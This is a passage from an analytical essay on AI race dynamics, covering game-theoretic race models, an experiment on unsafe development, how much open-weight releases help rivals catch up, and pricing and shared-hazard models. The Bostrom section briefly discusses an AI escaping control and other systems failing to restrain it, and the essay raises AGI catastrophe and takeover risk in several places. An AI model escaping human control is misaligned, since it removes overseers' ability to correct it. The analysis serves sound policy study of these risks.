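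*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later economics paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), examines a different danger of having more competitors. It models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. If the market for AGI is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

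Chip exports can increase a firm's resources as well as divide existing resources among more firms. In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models describe what perfectly rational competitors would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race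 lasted at least five rounds, after which any round could be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

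Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants were not significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. (They added the 10 percent group later.) People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses that followed these results. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This evidence is weak, because the association was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was not associated with more caution.

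The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a level race, a participant who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the other player had just chosen it. This suggests that one careless competitor can make another careless, although the analysis shows only an association. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. Winners had taken more risks than losers on average, as expected in a game where taking risks makes players faster.

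The experiment is some evidence that people in a race respond more to one another than to the size of the risk, but it is much weaker evidence on whether closer competition is dangerous. Every race had two players and the same rules, so the experiment could not test what happens when a third competitor joins. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe caused by AGI would harm everyone. And people playing a short game online don't have to consider regulators, reputation or staff, as a company does.

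### What a long lead can cost

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its whole lead to be safer, because the model gives it no other use for the lead. A real company could use the time to build a more capable system, or might think its current one is already safe enough. Bostrom says developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about ability, since they get more objective feedback about what a system can do. Outside researchers may be less biased, and may care more about safety because they have less to gain from the product. If they can examine the system only when it is open, a closed leader with plenty of time may use that time less well than an open developer with less of it.

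Apparent success can cause complacency too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that if the first AGI seems to behave well, companies and governments will stop worrying about later ones. They compare this to how states, having seen no nuclear war, act as if deterrence will work forever. This complacency could arise whether or not the leader was far ahead.

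These objections show that a lead does not guarantee caution, but not that a shorter lead would produce more of it. A company that is careless with a year's lead probably won't become careful when its lead shrinks to a month, unless the closer competition also brings outside scrutiny it would otherwise have escaped.

Concentration of power is a more serious objection. Bostrom agrees that closer competition makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of AGI. He quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued that if everyone has AI then no small group can have "AI superpower". Someone who thinks a takeover by a company or government is more likely than an accident could reasonably accept a closer race in order to prevent a takeover.

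Bostrom is sceptical that Musk's argument also applies to loss of control, with other AI systems holding back one that had escaped. The other systems might not act in people's interests, and systems built from shared code could have the same flaw and fail together. This second concern applies directly to the many developers who now adapt the same few open-weight models. Bostrom also thinks a world with many independent powers would find it harder to cooperate against dangerous technologies. He judges that a closer race is probably worse overall for humanity's long-term survival, but says the case for it is stronger if we give priority to people alive now, who would have a better chance of sharing in the benefits.

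### Is racing in a racer's own interest?

The argument so far is that racing is bad for the world but may be rational for each competitor. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not rational even for a country that would probably win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the case for racing. AGI may be possible soon, and whoever controls it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. If an authoritarian state might get there first, a democratic one seems to have no choice but to race. Some supporters add that racing need not harm safety much, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs for a country and its rival, using numbers meant only to rank the outcomes.

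| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The country does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when both race, the payoff is lower than 2, for several reasons:

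- Making AGI do what its developers intend would remove only one of the dangers. People could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to stop it, and rapid change could overwhelm institutions or gradually take decisions out of human hands.
- Many of the remedies are political, and laws and treaties take time.
- Much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't afford to stop when the answer is yes.
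- If development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1. This alone doesn't change the best choice, because 1 is still better than 0. They leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. The answer changes because one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

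Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, so racing gives the country a payoff of 1. If the country holds back, it gets 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in three. With the original payoff of 2 for racing, that chance would have to be more than two in three. So the more dangerous a race is, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back makes sense.

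The value of winning is also in doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination might require being far ahead, and that such a lead would be hard to keep. A rival could catch up by using distillation or by stealing the weights, since AI companies are not secure enough to stop a determined state. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Supporters of racing can answer that an AI able to do AI research might turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible but think it very uncertain.

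Their argument is more persuasive for governments than for companies, which can profit from being first without dominating anyone. Its strength also depends on whether the rival is already racing. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they fear that an American attempt to get there first would provoke it to race. If they are wrong about China, restraint is riskier than the calculation above suggests.

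Critics of open weights and exports think a race would be dangerous. This argument supports that view, but it also implies that able competitors don't have to race and might see that they shouldn't. The difficulty of keeping a lead makes winning less valuable, which should discourage racing, but it also leaves whoever is in front with less time to be careful.

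## How much does an open-weight release help a competitor catch up?

A shorter lead leaves less time for safety work, so the critics' case depends on how much releasing weights shortens the lead. Downloading the weights saves a competitor most of the computing needed to match the released model, but little of the computing needed to overtake the leaders. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones on general tests, so a release can bring a competitor close to the leaders.

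### What a rival can do with the weights

The most direct way for a competitor to use an open-weight model is to train it further, starting from the published weights instead of random numbers. The competitor can train the model on examples of the work it wants done, or set it problems and reward correct answers. Each round adjusts the weights a little, and the resulting model keeps most of the original's abilities and gains some new ones.

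A rival can use the released model as a teacher to train its own model, a method called distillation. The rival could also distill a hosted model, but if it has the weights, nobody can close its account or limit how many questions it asks, and it can see more than the finished answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. A hosted service usually returns only the text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but anyone running the weights can read every probability. If a teacher asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a 90 percent chance and "Sydney" 8 percent, the student learns the answer and which wrong answer is nearly plausible. But the most capable teachers are closed, so a rival may prefer to train on one of those, even with limited access.

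A released model can also produce training data that is better than its own usual answers. Suppose it solves a hard maths problem one time in ten. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If a program can check the answers, a competitor can train its own model on only the correct solutions. This works well in maths and programming, but less well where answers can't be checked reliably.

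Publishing the weights also reveals the model's design, because nobody can run a model without knowing how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. A rival can then copy a working design without paying for the experiments that ruled out the alternatives.

Finally, a company can sell a model it did not train. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models cost users 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones. One likely reason is that a company hosting someone else's model has no training costs to recover. But its competitors can host the same model, so it will struggle to charge enough to fund its own frontier model.

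### What the weights leave out

The recipient still needs chips, even to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each takes half a byte, the weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A medium-sized company can afford that, but pre-training a successor takes vastly more chips.

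The weights also contain no record of how the developer trained the model, including which data it chose, how it kept a long training run from failing and which ideas it tried and abandoned. Some developers describe part of this in papers, but they can publish weights without doing so, and the engineers who know the rest still work for the developer.

A release also gives away only one model, while its developer goes on to the next. If a model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out and a rival spends three months adapting it, the rival's product will be seven months behind, less whatever the rival's own work has added. The developer may later stop releasing weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an API, so companies that had built on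 Llama could not download it.

### How much computing power a release saves

Epoch estimates how much compute developers used to train many models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Its estimates allow a rough comparison of the compute used to train a base model and the compute used to adapt one. Each row of the table shows a model and a stronger version that the same developer later built on top of it. The calculation assumes that Epoch's figure for the later version includes the original training.

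| Original model and later version | Compute for the original (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total for the later version (10²⁴ FLOP) | Share saved by starting from the original's weights | Rise in capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.3 | 4.0 | About 80% | 133 to 142 |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.0 | 4.2 | About 70% | 141 to 146 |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | About 50% | 141 to 148 |

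The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. DeepSeek gained nine points on it with extra compute equal to about 21% of what it had already used to train V3. If training V3 had cost $100 million in compute, the extra work would have cost about $21 million at the same ratio, and a rival that downloaded V3 would have to pay only for the extra work.

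A rival would probably need more than $21 million, because DeepSeek had its own data and staff and knew the model well. Compute is also only part of the expense, since post-training takes so much labour. The saving is smaller when a developer does more of the work after the original training run, as Moonshot did for K2.5.

The saving is much smaller for a rival that wants to lead. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 66 on the same scale, 20 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Even if a rival could reuse all of V3's training in a model of that size, it would save only 5 percent. It might save nothing, because developers usually train a much larger model from scratch.

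### Who has built on released weights

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. Each smaller model's name includes the name of its base model. Reusing its competitors' models spared DeepSeek from pre-training six small models, but its strongest model, R1, did not depend on Qwen or Llama.

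Other companies reuse an entire model. Fireworks, an American company, hosts Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Epoch tested both models through its service. Fireworks announced that it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which is twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Fireworks therefore competes for OpenAI's customers, but that doesn't make it a competitor in the race to AGI, because hosting a model doesn't require the ability to train one.

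Ramp, which sells finance software, and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's released models to handle financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Both are customers that want a better tool and have no evident interest in building frontier models.

The best-known earlier case is Llama. As Björkegren recounts, Meta offered the first version to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights a week later. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but that July it let anyone download Llama 2. Developers soon produced many variants. This shows how quickly people will build on a capable model once they have it, though models then were much weaker and cheaper to train.

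There is less evidence about states. The alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes would be an example of a state applying a foreign model, not using one to approach the frontier. In all these cases the weights saved someone money or made a product possible, but none shows a follower reaching the frontier by adapting another developer's model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

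The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A rival that downloads the best open-weight model starts roughly that far behind.

Epoch calculated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

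Much depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the samples. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), a closed Google model from November 2025. The uncertainty ranges of K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap a great deal, so K2.6 may count as having caught up under such a generous test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

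On an average day, the best open-weight model was 8 points behind the best model overall. Epoch compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. The method could also overstate the gap, because outside testers often run open-weight models on third-party servers, and a poorly configured copy would make a model look weaker than it is.

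The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity alone. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, researchers gave models two kinds of test:

- 70 short tasks, from ones that a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.
- Simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

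On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. In 2025 AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cybersecurity appears to have narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the general lag, which averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, has grown slightly.

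Other measurements cover different models and skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a general test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models look at photographs of half-built furniture. The latest general figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

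| Source | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | The best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
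| Barry | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day, as it always does until someone publishes a better model. The smaller figures in December do not prove that the gap had narrowed since May, because Raschka used a different index from Epoch's.

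### Why a small average lag can mislead

An average combines tasks on which open-weight models are nearly level and tasks on which they are far behind. Kimi K3, for example, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But in the tests for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so the difference in ability is larger than the difference in steps completed.

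The lag on a particular task can also be much smaller than the average. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Zhang describes OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. For someone worried about misuse, a result like that matters more than the average lag.

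Measuring the gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large advances in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

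The same lag can matter more at one time than at another. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3's lag was similar, at 95 days. But Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. If closed models come close to AGI, a competitor four months behind them will have a far more powerful system than a competitor four months behind has now.

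### Does a small lag show that releases help rivals?

The fact that open-weight models are only months behind does not show that releases are what let competitors catch up. The lag measures how good the best downloadable model is, and its developer may have made it that good without using anyone else's released weights.

Independent research explains at least part of the closeness. Z.ai began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, two years before Llama, according to CAISI. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company, and by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion. It has the money and expertise to train its own base models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot also do. Other developers' releases may have given it useful ideas, but it did not need their weights to start.

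Distillation from closed models could explain some of the rest. American officials have accused Moonshot of it, and The Decoder suggests that it may be why Kimi K3 does so badly at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if closed models refuse many hacking requests, because a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But the weakness could also come from Moonshot putting less effort into cybersecurity. If distillation is the main cause, followers are catching up through the leaders' hosted services, and ending weight releases would not stop them.

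Access to chips is another possible cause, though the open-weight developers seem to have managed with less compute. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's ECI score, less than six months after GPT-5's release and with roughly one-eleventh of the estimated compute. The scores and compute estimates don't show whether Moonshot found more efficient methods, learned them from published research or distilled a stronger model.

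The effect of a release depends on what a rival would have used without it. On 3 December 2026, someone who could not download Kimi K3.1 Pro could have downloaded Amazon Ergo instead. Closed models had reached Ergo's score 84 days before they reached Kimi's. So on that date, Kimi's availability gave downloaders at most 84 extra days of frontier progress, and less if another open-weight model scored between the two. The effect would be far larger if no other good open-weight model existed.

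How much a release helps also depends on the rival. A laboratory that already trains models near the frontier gains some data, a design to compare with its own and perhaps a useful teacher model. A company or state that has never pre-trained a large model gains much more, because it can skip the most expensive stage and start by adapting the released model. Releases are therefore more likely to add competitors some months behind the leaders than competitors level with them. In the race models, the leader's safety depends mostly on the nearest rival, so these newcomers would add little pressure at first. They would add more if they could use their head start to get the money, chips and staff needed to train the next model themselves.

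## Do open-weight releases strengthen or weaken the incentive to race?

In theory, an open-weight release can strengthen or weaken the incentive to race. It can bring a company or a state within a few months of the leaders, which adds competitors, although being able to race doesn't necessarily give them a reason to. It also makes winning less profitable, because customers who might have paid the leading companies can use a free model instead.

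### What a free competitor does to the price of a lead

Suppose a customer can download an open-weight model worth $1 a day, while a company sells a closed model worth $3 a day. The customer will pay at most $2 a day for the closed model, because it can get $1 of that value for free from the open one. A closed developer can therefore charge only for its advantage over the best open model.

Now suppose the company could build an upgrade worth $4 a day. The revenue the upgrade would add depends on how good the open model is.

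| Daily value of the open model | Price of the current closed model | Price of the upgrade | Revenue the upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| $2 | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| $3.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

When the open model's value rises from $1 to $2, the company loses revenue, but upgrading its closed model is worth as much to it as before. Once the open model is better than the current closed one, the upgrade is worth less. With a million customers and 100 days of sales, the upgrade would bring in $100 million if the open model were worth $1 or $2, but $50 million if it were better than the current closed model. If the upgrade cost $80 million to build, the company would build it only in the first two cases.

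Just expecting a better open model can also discourage an upgrade. If the open model is worth $1 for the first 50 days and $3.50 for the next 50, the upgrade adds $75 million in all, which is less than it costs.

In this model, an open-weight release never makes the company race harder. Patents and copyright rest on the similar idea that people invest less in making something if others can get it for free. Competition between closed companies would push prices down further, unless each company's AI model was the best at something different.

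Somebody still has to pay for the chips that run the open model. If that costs 50 cents a day, the closed company can charge up to 50 cents a day more than it could if the open model were free to run. This reduces the effect of a release but doesn't reverse it.

### Why developers might speed up anyway

Innovation economists also describe an opposite effect, in which firms innovate to escape close competitors. The model above leaves this out because it assumes that every extra dollar of advantage earns the company a dollar. Suppose instead that the company can charge for all of the first dollar of advantage but only half of the rest, perhaps because customers bargain harder over large bills. When the open model is worth $1, the upgrade raises the company's advantage from $2 to $3 and its revenue by only 50 cents. When the open model is a closer competitor, worth $3, the company earns nothing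 from its current model, and the upgrade raises its revenue by a full dollar, twice as much as before.

If the open model is worth $3.50, the reward falls back to 50 cents. So a release may speed a company up when the open model matches the company's current model, and slow it down when the open model is close to the best the company could build next.

Open-weight releases also make it cheaper to compete. For example, a follower would stay out of the race if it could earn $100 million from a closed model but had to spend $120 million to train it. If a release halved its potential earnings to $50 million but let it adapt a published model for $30 million, the follower would expect a $20 million profit and enter.

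Founders may not respond to falling profits as quickly as the model implies. They tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, so it could take years of poor returns to discourage them. In the meantime, each release pushes them to stay ahead. A developer that would prefer AI to progress slowly might also still want a reputation for having the best open model, because that attracts recruits and perhaps future customers. If a competitor publishes a better one, the developer has a reason to release its next model sooner.

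The pricing model fits governments worst, because a government that wants AI for strategic advantage won't care much that a free model has cut the price of chatbots. But a release that brings its researchers close to the frontier could lead it to race instead of spending its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI. A release therefore makes racing cheaper for both companies and governments, but the loss of profits matters mainly to companies.

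### A shared danger and a prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of disaster, which the pricing model leaves out. The laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

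A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. If laboratories go slower, they therefore know more about safety when they reach each dangerous stage, but they also spend longer in it.

The winner gets a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

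Gan then defines a laboratory's hurdle as the least that another month's delay would have to reduce danger for the laboratory to accept it. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 points, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

For one of three level laboratories, the hurdle works out as follows:

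1. A month's delay costs the laboratory 0.25 percent of what it expects to gain, because money that arrives later is worth less.
2. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times what the laboratory expects to end up with on average, so this costs it another 2.5 percent.
3. The delay therefore costs 2.75 percent in total. But a laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger. It will accept the month only if the same delay by all three would lower the danger by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points.

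If a common rule slowed all three laboratories, none would lose ground to the others, and each would benefit from the whole reduction in danger. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the danger by only 0.25 points. Racing laboratories refuse any delay that lowers the danger by an amount between the two thresholds, even though all would be better off if they accepted it together.

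The racing hurdle is *Nr + κ(N − 1)π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The table shows the results when *κ* is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times the rest of a laboratory's value.

| Laboratories | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of compute spent on capability | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
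|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 points | 95%, the most possible | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are scenario calculations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and chose *κ* so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability. The row for three racing laboratories is therefore an assumption, and the results are the differences between it and the other rows. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the gap between racing and coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

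The effect of an extra laboratory also depends on the table's assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five. The model also treats all laboratories as equally well equipped. A newcomer that starts from published weights would have far less compute than the leaders, so the step from three laboratories to four probably overstates the effect of a release.

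Defenders of open weights say that releases help outside researchers make AI safer. In Gan's model, competition cancels part of such a gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and laboratories kept spending 50 percent of their compute on capability, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing laboratories respond to the lower danger by raising that share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

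### What would happen if everyone published everything

Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. If every laboratory published each capability discovery immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. No laboratory could get a head start, so working faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize.

Sharing the frontier also leads each laboratory to weigh the loss from waiting against the whole danger, as the common rule does. When one of three laboratories does extra research, it brings everyone's finish forward and raises the danger, each by a third as much as if all three had done it, so the two effects stay in proportion. The laboratory's hurdle falls to 0.25 points. If head starts stopped mattering but the laboratories kept their research separate, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 12 percent, compared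 with 6 percent under complete openness.

Gan explains why real releases don't achieve this. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. At the model's sensitivity, a four-month head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.35. Research that a laboratory never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which can use whatever domestic laboratories publish. If those rivals kept their own research secret, they could build on everyone else's work and pull ahead.

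An open-weight release is even further from this ideal, because it reveals a finished model but not the methods behind it, and the leading laboratories do not publish their best models. The slower pace also depends on every laboratory taking part. Gan calculates what happens when one laboratory slows down alone, but not when one publishes alone. If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent instead of 6 percent.

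### More competitors for a smaller prize

Real releases fall between the cases Gan calculates. They may add competitors, which speeds up the race in the main case. They may also slow the race by making a head start less valuable, because followers catch up sooner and customers have a free alternative. If a head start improved the odds half as much as assumed, three laboratories would spend only 8 percent of their compute on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. The chance would also be about 49 percent if the prize were worth a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half.

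In Gan's formula, adding a fourth, fully equipped laboratory raises the hurdle, but it returns to 8.3 points if *κ*, the usefulness of a head start, falls by about a quarter. A release that brought in such a competitor would therefore slow the race if it reduced *κ* by more than that, and speed it up if it reduced *κ* by only 10 percent. Nobody has measured *κ*, so this calculation doesn't establish which effect is larger in practice. But a competitor with little compute would add less pressure to race, which makes the slowing effect more likely to be the larger one among companies.

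For states, open-weight releases could easily strengthen the incentive to race. A free model does little to reduce the military value of being first, but it increases the number of able competitors.

Gan leaves out revenue earned before the race ends, while the pricing model includes only that revenue. If releases reduce it, laboratories may be unable to pay for the compute they want, which would slow them even if the final prize did not shrink. However, investors who care mainly about the final prize could make up the shortfall.

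### Why developers publish their models

It isn't obvious why a developer in a race would publish a model if doing so helps its rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses this as a game in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor as possible, or as little behind. A developer that publishes gains something from the community, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits. Its competitors gain too, because they can study the model and build on it. So the developer publishes if its own gain exceeds the improvement in its best competitor's position.

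Suppose one developer has a score of 10 and another a score of 6, and either would gain 1 point by publishing. The follower's release would give the leader only 0.3 points, because the leader already knows most of what the follower knows. The follower therefore publishes, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 3.3. But the leader's release would teach the follower more, giving it 2 points. That would cut the leader's advantage from 4 points to 3, so the leader keeps its model closed. This fits the pattern in which the leading American companies sell access to closed models while the Chinese companies behind them publish.

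In this model, each developer considers only its best competitor. If there is a third developer with a score of 7, and the follower's release lifts that developer's score to 9, the follower loses nothing, because its best competitor is still the leader, now at 10.3. But the leader now has a rival 1.3 points behind it instead of 3. A release can therefore make sense for the developer that publishes it and still increase the pressure on the leader, which is what critics worry about.

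The analysis can't show whether anyone would race harder as a result, because it treats the progress each developer makes on its own as fixed. It also measures the social benefit of openness by total scientific progress, without counting risk. Mladenovic and colleagues don't estimate the gains from publishing, so their explanation of who publishes is plausible but untested.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They analyse a company that can offer a general-purpose AI model, on open or closed terms, to a specialist firm that adapts it. When the AI model is weak, the company may gain by opening it at least partly, because the specialist can then improve it cheaply and attract more customers. When the AI model is strong enough to sell without that help, the company prefers to keep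 it closed and charge for access. Google, for instance, publishes weaker models alongside its stronger closed ones.

OpenAI's history fits this too. It published the weights of GPT-1 and released GPT-2 in stages, then kept GPT-3 closed. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, but Björkegren recounts that some observers noted the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful.

If these models are right, followers may stop publishing once they catch up, and the best open-weight models will tend to stay somewhat behind the frontier. Complete openness would then be hardest to get from the leaders, whose participation matters most. But companies may have other motives. According to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, said that large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft publish models mostly for publicity and to get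 people using their technology. He also said that nobody really knows why Chinese laboratories do it.

### What bond prices suggest investors expect

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect different things from open and closed AI. The study covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, and tracks interest rates on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. In theory, these rates should rise when people expect either great wealth or extinction, because either would make saving less important.

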